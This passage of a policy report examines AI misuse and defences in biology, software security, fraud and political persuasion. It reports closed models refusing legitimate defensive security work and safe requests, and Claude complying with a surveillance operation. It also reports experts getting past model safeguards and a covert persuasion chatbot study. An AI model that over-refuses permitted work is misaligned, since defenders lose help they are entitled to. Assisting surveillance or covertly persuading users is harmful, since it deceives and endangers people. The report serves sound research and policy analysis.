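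Anthropic's own investigators estimated uplift by judgement, without a comparison group. The Yemeni and Russian weapons builders already had expertise and hardware, and nobody knows how far they would have got with another model. In hacking, the company stresses lower costs and greater speed more than new methods. Most intrusions relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, though one hacktivist used a previously unknown weakness in website software.

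The company has interests of its own. WDBO, a Florida radio station, noted that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. Seven of the company's cases also accuse competitors. But it admits several embarrassing failures. In one Chinese surveillance operation, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it.

### What OpenAI and Google found

OpenAI's findings were similar until October 2026. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two campaigns that probably originated in China. One blamed data centres for Americans' electricity bills. Both stayed in category one, and most of their posts drew little or no visible response.

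OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* later described one Russian and one Iranian campaign. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reported that OpenAI rated them four and five on a six-point scale, and that they were the first it had considered high-impact. The Iranian campaign placed nearly 100 articles in real news outlets under invented names, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). These campaigns are important exceptions to the finding that AI-assisted propaganda rarely reaches anyone.

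However, ChatGPT may have been only partly responsible for the operation's results. The Russians set up a research centre in Latin America and hired local staff who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that these employees, rather than ChatGPT, seem to have produced much of what the centre published.

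Google has a wider view because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's cases as well as on the use of Gemini, Google's own model. In May the group reported an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. It believes AI helped to develop the exploit, the first such case it had found. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that early discovery may have prevented this. Investigators who start from an exploit have to infer how it was made, whereas an AI developer can read the requests sent to its model. Google (2026) had also reported frequent attempts by private companies all over the world to copy its models, so the problem is not confined to the Chinese companies that Anthropic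 names.

People also use AI to protect themselves from crime. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams about three times as often as criminals used it to commit them (The Washington Times, 2025).

### What a developer can and cannot see

Anthropic came across both the Yemeni guidance software and the chikungunya application, which no bank regulator or health ministry would have done. It could trace some otherwise unrelated cases to the same networks of fake accounts. Seeing misuse early also helps it counter influence campaigns, which a social media company usually notices only once the posts are circulating.

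People running covert influence campaigns sometimes tell a model what they hide from others. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers to disguise their location, then named their institutions in conversation with Claude. Russian operatives in Latin America used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, which helped expose campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026).

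Even so, each developer sees only part of an operation. The dating studio used Claude for conversation, a second company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third to make pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes actors who switch models at different stages of their work. Sharing information can partly make up for this. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a network of fake political accounts in Kenya, and a group that tracks Wagner alerted Anthropic to the operation in Bangui.

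Open-weight models are a larger blind spot because people can run them unobserved. OpenAI notes that China's covert online operations favour Chinese open-weight models run locally. A Chinese military researcher used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences, with targets in Taiwan, and ran a private model alongside it. The misuse that developers report may therefore come disproportionately from people who were careless or wanted the best model.

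A developer can also see much more misuse than it can stop. Anthropic can refuse a request, close an account and warn others, but it cannot arrest a fraudster, inspect a laboratory or switch off Lakana 360. The agencies that can do these things may learn of a case only if the company tells them, and Anthropic says it shares intelligence with them "where appropriate".

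## Biology and software: two defences under pressure from AI

DNA suppliers can refuse suspicious orders and software makers can repair flaws, whichever AI model an attacker used. Both defences predate chatbots, but AI has visibly put pressure on software makers by finding flaws faster than they can fix them. The pressure on DNA suppliers is harder to judge, because biological attacks are so rare that researchers have to estimate AI's contribution from experiments.

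### Novices at a desk and in a laboratory

Two studies from February 2026 measured how much AI helps people with little or no training in biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested them on computer-based problems, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested them on laboratory work. Both compared people who could use AI with people who could use the internet but not AI. Both relied mainly on models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had released by mid-2025, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the tasks than with the models.

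| | On a computer (Zhang and colleagues) | In a laboratory (Hong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57: 10 from non-scientific fields and 47 with technical backgrounds | 153, mostly undergraduates |
| Work | Eight sets of questions and design problems | Five tasks, three of which formed the core |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest problems | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Result without AI | About 5% correct | 5 of 76 finished the core tasks (6.6%) |
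| Result with AI | Over 17% correct | 4 of 77 finished the core tasks (5.2%) |
| Statistically significant? | Yes | No |

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI were about three and a half times as accurate as novices without it. The study describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the figure, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. On a set of virology troubleshooting questions, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts scored 22%. The comparison with experts is rough because they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

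AI gave no advantage on one long virology problem, where people with it scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. Everyone had received the key research paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed much of the work AI would have done. Nearly 90% of the people with AI gave no sign of having trouble getting past the models' safeguards.

The laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025. Participants had safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to work out which of the stocked materials they needed. The core tasks were to grow cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Together these tasks stand in for rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence.

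So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The organisers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With the numbers they got, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but anything from a small harm (0.74) to a large benefit (2.62) was plausible. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The lack of a significant difference is therefore consistent with a modest benefit, though probably not with one as large as on the computer tasks.

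### What held the novices back

A laboratory project fails if any essential part of it fails. Suppose 5% of novices can write a sound plan for some project, and 6% of people with a sound plan can carry it out. Then 0.3% of novices succeed. If AI raises the first figure to 17% and leaves the second unchanged, about 1% succeed. The success rate more than triples, but it could not exceed 6% even if every novice had a sound plan. A lack of hands-on skill therefore limits how far better advice can increase the danger, but does not prevent the increase.

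Materials impose a similar limit, which Hong's trial did not test because it provided a stocked laboratory. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that this limit has weakened as custom DNA has become cheaper and standard kits have simplified the work. It also describes a small laboratory pilot from 2024 in which AI gave no visible advantage. All eight participants, including those who had only the internet, did surprisingly well, but the tasks were fairly basic.

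Bad advice explains some of the failures in Hong's trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), of RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA assembly task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. According to the notebooks, just 29 had used the right materials and method, so the success rate among people who started correctly may have been as high as 41%. The researchers also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. A repeat of the trial could therefore find more uplift even if the novices had no more manual skill.

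AISI is more confident that AI helps with laboratory work. Its internal studies found that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. However, it has not published results for a comparison group, and people who ask more questions may be more diligent. Hong and colleagues found no such link for growing cells, the only task where they could test for one. AISI also confirmed in a laboratory that some AI-written protocols work. By 2025 the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts on AISI's troubleshooting questions, and that year they first beat experts at diagnosing problems from photographs. This kind of help could make up for some of a novice's missing experience, but 40% of the AI group in Hong's trial never uploaded a picture.

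Automation could also reduce the need for skilled laboratory workers. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare the supplies and deal with some equipment failures, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to warn against relying on attackers' inexperience as protection. Their warning is persuasive because nobody maintains this barrier, and it may weaken with each new model. Governments have more control over the supply of materials.

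### Who checks an order for DNA

Laboratories often order custom-made DNA online. Suppliers that screen orders use software to compare each requested sequence with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins. Staff then investigate any match and check who the customer is. The system resembles the EU's rules on explosives ingredients, but a DNA supplier has an advantage over a shop that sells fertiliser because the order describes what the customer wants made.

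American nucleic acid suppliers began screening voluntarily in the 2000s. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a progression of reactive steps by companies and the federal government.

| Date | Step in the United States |
|---|---|
| 2002 | Scientists make poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which alerts companies to the danger |
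| Mid-2000s | Private groups develop screening software |
| 2010 | The government issues its first guidance, which is voluntary |
| April 2024 | The White House publishes a framework for federally funded researchers |
| May 2025 | President Trump orders officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days |
| August 2025 | The deadline passes without a replacement |
| November 5, 2026 | The White House issues the new policy, 15 months late |
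| October 2027 | The policy is due to take full effect |

The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), came out of President Biden's executive order on AI. Under the framework, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screened orders, but suppliers certified their own compliance. The new policy has outside checks and penalties, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which campaigns for stronger screening, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

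- **Buyers:** Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Violators can lose their funding and become ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.
- **Suppliers:** They must verify customers, screen all orders above a short minimum length, report suspicious ones and keep records for at least eight years.
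- **Screening services:** The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, maintains the list of dangerous sequences and tests whether the screening works. The services report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI.
- **Benchtop machines:** A new machine must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

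Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt. A supplier with both exempt and non-exempt customers may decide to screen everyone, but one with only exempt customers has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises in Chinese an account of the policy from *Science*, which includes criticism from several biosecurity experts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules leave out benchtop machines already in use and apply only in the United States. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still expected the policy to make misuse harder.

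A law could cover private customers too. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA signed an open letter asking Congress for one, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Suppliers that screen have a reason to want regulation, because they have had to compete with cheaper ones that don't. Both chambers of Congress have bipartisan bills. NTI wants them merged and passed early in the Congress that meets in January 2027, with binding rules to follow within a year. Even on that timetable, rules for private customers would not arrive before 2028.

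Europe is no further ahead. Britain published guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers to check orders and customers but does not require them to. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a biotechnology law that includes screening. ARI (2026), an American group that campaigns for AI safeguards, cited the proposal as international progress. The European Parliament and national governments must agree on the text before it becomes law. If that took 22 months from the proposal, as it did for the Digital Services Act, the law would be ready in October 2027, and suppliers would probably get more time to comply.

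Foreign suppliers could adopt American rules without a treaty, because they want American customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks this incentive may do more than diplomacy to spread the rules. Even campaigners have modest targets for now. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Because some suppliers would remain unprotected, they also want policies to keep would-be attackers from learning which ones.

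### A head start for software defenders

In software, defenders got the new technology first. From April 2026, about a dozen partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, could use Mythos Preview to search for flaws in their own products and in shared open-source code. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

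A flaw the model finds is of little use to defenders until someone confirms it and writes a fix. Anthropic therefore hired security professionals to check reports before sending them privately to the software's maintainers, many of whom are unpaid volunteers. Without these checks, false alarms could have taken up time the maintainers needed for real fixes.

The head start was short. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) note in *CyberDualEval* that OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5 to the public, with hacking skills similar to or slightly better than those of Mythos Preview. One company's restraint could delay the spread of these skills only until a competitor caught up. But the flaws that the partners repaired in the meantime could no longer be exploited on updated computers, whichever model an attacker used.

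Public models' safeguards against hacking can also obstruct defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. When Hugging Face's staff asked leading models for help responding to the break-in, the models refused some critical defensive work, and the staff switched to open-weight models.

Saebo and colleagues tested ten models to see how common this problem is. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything and succeeded at about 60% of the risky tasks. Classifying requests as safe or risky is partly a matter of opinion, and pairs of the experts who did so disagreed in about 18% of cases. Even so, the result suggests that refusals can delay a defender while an attacker downloads another model.

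### More flaws than people to fix them

By mid-November 2026, public databases had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). VulnCheck, a security company that tracks which flaws attackers use, attributes most of the increase to AI. Most of these flaws had probably been there for some time, and defenders could not fix them until someone found them.

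Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of the recorded flaws, much the same share as before. Because twice as many flaws have been recorded, the number exploited has also doubled, to roughly 1,400 this year. The share could still rise as attackers get to the flaws recorded only recently.

Large companies have kept up better than volunteers. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). Its first monthly batch, in October 2003, fixed seven. But every customer has to install the patches, and companies that test them first now have far more to test.

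Results from Project Glasswing have been much less impressive. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026). About 4% were therefore marked as fixed seven months after the project began. The list may understate progress, because some reports were recent and maintainers may repair a flaw before anyone updates its entry. It also doesn't show how dangerous the remaining flaws are. Still, a gap this large suggests that finding flaws is no longer the main difficulty. Maintainers have to understand each report, write a repair that breaks nothing else and release it, and AI has sped up this work less than the search for flaws.

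### The PHP emergency

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On October 21, 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to work out how to exploit them before websites could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

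Within five days, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. Nobody had yet reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). The WannaCry worm had struck 59 days after Microsoft released a patch that many English hospitals had still not installed. A hospital that took two months to install the PHP fix would have been exposed for almost all of that time.

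The emergency shows the software industry's defence at its best. The developers repaired a flaw affecting most of the web without waiting for a government, and large sites could go offline for a while. Their success depended on treating two flaws as an emergency, which nobody can do for the thousands of queued reports.

### One defence waits for people, the other for law

The software industry's adaptation lag can be just days for a single urgent flaw. The delay in clearing the backlog comes from a shortage of skilled maintainers, which more funding could reduce fairly quickly. AI could also help with the repairs. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic expect powerful models to give defenders the advantage in the end, after a difficult transition. That is plausible for companies such as Microsoft that can pay for both the models and the staff, but less so for an old hospital scanner that only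 its manufacturer can update.

DNA screening has had the opposite problem. Suitable software has existed for about twenty years and much of the industry uses it, but no American law requires every supplier to. If the 2002 poliovirus experiment was the first credible warning, the lag between warning and policy will reach 25 years in October 2027, when the new policy takes full effect for publicly funded laboratories. The phase-in period alone lasts 340 days, which may be long enough for open-weight models to acquire a dangerous capability that first appeared in AI on the day the policy was announced.

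Responding to an attack also takes longer in biology than in software. A software maker can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, whereas the closest equivalent in biology is a vaccine. Covid-19 vaccines arrived unusually fast, but the first fully tested one was still authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. Biology therefore needs more of its protection in place before an attack, even though the evidence of rising danger is stronger in software.

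### Help from one field to the other

The restriction on Mythos Preview helped both fields to some extent, because it delayed public access to the model's knowledge of biology as well as its hacking skills. The benefit to biology was probably small, given the model's modest gains in virology.

Filters on public models have not carried over as well from biology to other kinds of misuse. AISI tested two models released six months apart. Its experts needed ten minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the second's. AISI found that safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often much easier to defeat, partly because companies had designed some of the new filters for biology alone.

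Both fields now give defenders early access to AI systems. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government will contribute £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic will together contribute up to £200 million, largely in computing, free use of models and access to their most capable systems. The announcement does not mention Glasswing, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. The lab will also need its own biologists, since software experts cannot test vaccines.

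Watermarking may help DNA suppliers screen orders. Google DeepMind first used its SynthID watermark on AI-made pictures, and NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes an experimental version for AI-designed proteins. The watermark could give a supplier more confidence in an order's origin. But it cannot identify designs from tools that don't add one, so suppliers would still have to screen every order.

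Progress in one field can also weaken protection in the other. Some developers of specialised biology tools withhold technical details to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether general coding models can recreate such tools from limited public information. If they can, withholding details will offer less protection as coding models improve, and a regulator who monitors only biology models will not anticipate the change.

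The two defences also depend on the same agency. NIST, which must now set standards for DNA screening and test whether it works, also runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds details such as severity ratings to the public list of software flaws. NIST was already far behind on this work in 2024, before the AI surge. The two jobs need different specialists, but their funding comes from one budget. The new screening policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University, quoted by 王, doubted that the money was certain.

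## Fraud and political persuasion: two defences under pressure from AI

A software patch cannot protect people from being persuaded by a scam call or a political message. A model that argues more convincingly helps both fraudsters and propagandists, but the damage from fraud is easier to undo. A bank can sometimes stop or return a fraud victim's payment, while nobody can trace and withdraw a deceived voter's ballot.

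### What AI changes for a fraudster

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call on which the financial officer and several colleagues seemed to confirm the request. The employee sent HK$200 million (about US$25 million) to five bank accounts in 15 transfers, and learned that everyone else on the call was fake only after checking with head office.

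Fraudsters were impersonating executives by email long before this. The trick is one form of business email compromise, which the FBI says led to American losses of $3 billion in 2025. In the Arup case, the fraudsters used AI to overcome a doubt that their email had raised. Companies often tell staff to check a strange email by speaking to the sender, so a convincing fake call both supports the lie and defeats the check.

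Scammers use AI to fake voices and faces. They also use it to make social media profiles and identity documents, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Clumsy grammar is no longer much help in spotting a scam.

AI may affect fraud most through long conversations. In a romance or investment scam, the criminal often spends weeks gaining the victim's trust before asking for money. Gangs in Southeast Asia have held trafficked workers in guarded compounds to write the messages. The studio that ran invented dating profiles with Claude showed that a model can hold thousands of such conversations at once.

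### How much of the loss involves AI

The FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report for 2025. PPC Land reports that the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. These made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

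Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion from 2024 to 2025. Even if AI caused all the AI-related losses, they would explain only about a fifth of that increase. But the count of AI-related losses depends on what victims notice. Someone who never realises that a voice was cloned will not mention AI, and the FBI acknowledges that its figure may be too low. The figure can also overstate AI's effect, because it includes the whole loss even if AI only produced a profile picture for a scam that would have worked anyway.

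British figures divide payment fraud into two kinds. In unauthorised fraud, a criminal uses someone's card or account without permission. In authorised push payment fraud, the criminal tricks the customer into sending the money. AI that is better at conversation and impersonation should mainly help criminals commit the second kind.

| | 2025 | Change on 2024 | First half of 2026 | Change on first half of 2025 |
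|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | £703.4m | −5% | £343.5m | −2% |
| Authorised | £576.4m | +19% | £316m | +22% |

The 2025 figures come from Payment Expert (2026) and the 2026 figures from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The pattern is consistent with AI helping criminals to deceive people, but it is weak evidence for this because banks have made stolen cards harder to use, which would push criminals towards tricking customers even without AI. IBTimes UK's *What Is a Deepfake?* (2026) reports that British banks have warned about deepfakes, cloned voices and invented identities, but the loss totals do not separate the cases that involved them.

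### Britain makes the banks pay

Since October 7, 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most customers whom criminals trick into sending money to another British account. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. The compulsory refund is capped at £85,000. A bank can deduct up to £100 or refuse to refund a customer who was grossly careless, but it can do neither if the customer was vulnerable.

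Making the receiving bank pay was an important change. Criminals need accounts to collect the money, and a bank that let them open one had previously borne little of the cost. The rule gives both banks a reason to invest in prevention, however the criminal deceives the customer.

The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which examined the rule's first year. Losses from scams over Faster Payments, the main British system for bank transfers, were about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Banks refunded 65% of losses, up from 54%. Counting only claims that qualify under the rule, refunds covered 88% of losses in the first 18 months, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026).

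The fall in losses seems to contradict the rise in the table. However, Frontier Economics dates each scam by when it happened, while the banks' figures use the date the bank closed the claim. Victims of investment scams may take more than a year to report them, so many claims closed in 2025 concerned scams from before the rule. This delay explains less of the increase in 2026, when the number of cases rose by 25% in the first half of the year. Purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that never arrive, made up 69% of all cases, and most buyers notice fairly soon that they have been cheated.

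Frontier Economics could not compare Britain with an otherwise identical country that lacked the rule. Its best evidence is that the firms with the worst records improved most. The five that had received the most fraud, relative to their total payments, cut that rate by 52% to 94%. Some of this improvement may be chance, since firms tend to do better after an unusually bad year. AI and the growth of online payments might also have pushed losses up without the rule, in which case the rule prevented more than £73 million in losses, but Frontier Economics could not estimate that effect.

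Criminals also seem to have moved to payments that the rule does not cover. Losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, although the cryptocurrency losses were already growing before the rule. The rule's estimated net benefit is £17 million to £29 million a year after the banks' extra costs. That falls to between −£4 million and £8 million if we assume that the rule caused all of the growth in international scams and that slow-to-report scams fell as much as the others.

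Some firms told Frontier Economics that their new controls helped against other types of fraud, while others said the work had taken staff and money away from fighting those other types. The evidence for the strain assumption is therefore mixed, even within one industry.

Compulsory refunds for bank transfer scams arrived about eight years after the consumer group Which? made a formal complaint in September 2016. Many large banks had adopted a voluntary refund code in 2019. Which? notes that the compulsory version still does not cover transfers within the same bank or to other countries. The regulator planned a formal consultation on improvements for December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

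### Australia and Singapore include other companies

British banks pay for scams that mostly begin on other companies' services. In the first half of 2026, 58% of authorised fraud cases started on online platforms and 16% through phone calls or texts. Each route accounted for a third of the losses. The banks' trade association, UK Finance, wants technology and telecoms companies to contribute to the cost of prevention. It has an obvious interest in that, but when the Payment Systems Regulator published the evaluation, it also said those companies should do much more.

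Australia's Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework Act in February 2025. The government said it intended to apply this single law first to banks, telecoms firms and certain digital platforms. Companies covered by the Act must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams, and to help victims. Fines can exceed A$50 million. Each industry has its own regulator for scams, and the competition authority, the ACCC, oversees the whole system and collects intelligence. A phone company's warning about a text message that leads people to a fake bank can therefore reach the bank being impersonated.

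The duties apply to an industry only after a minister designates it, and detailed codes then set out what each industry must do. Australia had some success before passing the law. The National Anti-Scam Centre, which brings government and companies together, opened in July 2023, and reported losses fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to about A$2 billion in 2024. The centre was not the only cause, but the fall suggests that sharing information can help even before new penalties apply.

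Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 16, 2024, decides who pays by going through a sequence.

1. If the bank failed in a listed duty, such as sending the customer an immediate alert, the bank bears the loss.
2. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms firm did not, for example by failing to filter texts with known fraudulent links, the telecoms firm pays.
3. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss, although the customer can still take the case to a dispute service.

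This gives companies clear tasks but covers few scams. It applies to phishing in which a criminal obtains someone's login details through a fake website and then moves the money. It does not cover scams in which the victim makes the transfer after weeks of conversation, the type that AI seems most likely to make easier. For such cases, a separate measure in Singapore has allowed police since July 2025 to order banks to restrict the account of someone who insists on paying a suspected scammer.

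An example shows the differences most clearly. Suppose a fake investment advert on a social network, followed by several phone calls, persuades a man to send the equivalent of £20,000 to a criminal's account at another bank in his own country.

| | Companies that could owe him money | What he has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | His bank and the receiving bank, half each | That criminals tricked him; carelessness rarely counts against him |
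| Australia, once the duties apply | Any of the banks, the telecoms firm or the platform | That a company failed in its duties |
| Singapore | None under the framework, because he made the payment himself | Not applicable |

Britain's rule is the easiest for the victim to use, but the platform and the phone company pay nothing under it. Australia's rule covers every company in the chain, but the victim may have to argue over which one failed.

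Fraud fits the first premise of the argument about AI, because its victims lose money through the same route, a payment made under false pretences. It contradicts the second, because this one kind of harm passes through three industries, each with its own regulator and information about only part of the crime. This was already true before generative AI, when the messages came from a call centre.

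### Three tests of AI's power to persuade

Researchers can measure persuasion more directly than fraud because they can survey people's opinions before and after a conversation but cannot ethically defraud them.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Making a model larger or letting it tailor arguments to the individual had less effect. The methods that increased persuasion also made the models' claims less accurate.

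This complicates the third premise, that one capability advance raises several dangers at once. Much of the gain in persuasiveness came from training a model specifically to persuade, which a developer could decline to do. But anyone can write better instructions, and people with an open-weight model can do the training themselves.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations to compare AI with skilled humans. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI persuader. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

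| Human persuaders | Shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at points in their earlier conversations.

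AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only matched the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much participants changed their opinions, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were poor at noticing false ones.

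In a final experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased the average donation by about 7p compared with a non-political chat, while AI increased it by 21p. This is the closest of the experiments to fraud, though giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from handing over one's savings.

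Most of the change in opinion faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

Participants in these studies had agreed to a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that slipped its arguments into everyday use. They built an assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. Two other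 groups had an ordinary assistant, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation.

The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from zero. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was just detectable and about a tenth the size of the open one.

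The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen. This rarity only partly explains the group's smaller shift in opinion, because even people who encountered the arguments in passing remarks changed their views much less than those who heard a sustained case in the open conversation. Users in the covert group were also more likely to find the assistant biased and less willing to recommend it.

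Small effects can decide close elections. If 30% of voters used such a chatbot and 1% of them switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 0.6 percentage points. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by less than half that. But Velez and colleagues chose basic income as their topic because few people hold firm views on it, and they expect a smaller effect in a high-profile election.

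These results are less reassuring about fraud. A political campaign has to influence many people, most of whom don't want to discuss politics, but a scammer can contact a million people and profit from ten who reply. Those ten have also chosen to keep talking, which is when AI persuades best.

### Who defends an election

A bank knows when a customer has lost money, but no equivalent institution exists for persuasion. Much persuasion is also a legitimate part of democracy, so an official who tried to protect voters from persuasive arguments would be doing something worse than what most propagandists do.

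Election bodies mostly deal with voting and campaign money. Britain's Electoral Commission requires online campaign material to show who paid for it but does not judge whether the material is true. Police can investigate false statements about a candidate's personal character. In September 2024 the American Federal Election Commission decided not to write new rules for AI in campaign adverts. It said its existing ban on impersonating candidates applied whatever technology people used, but that ban is narrow and mainly binds campaigns.

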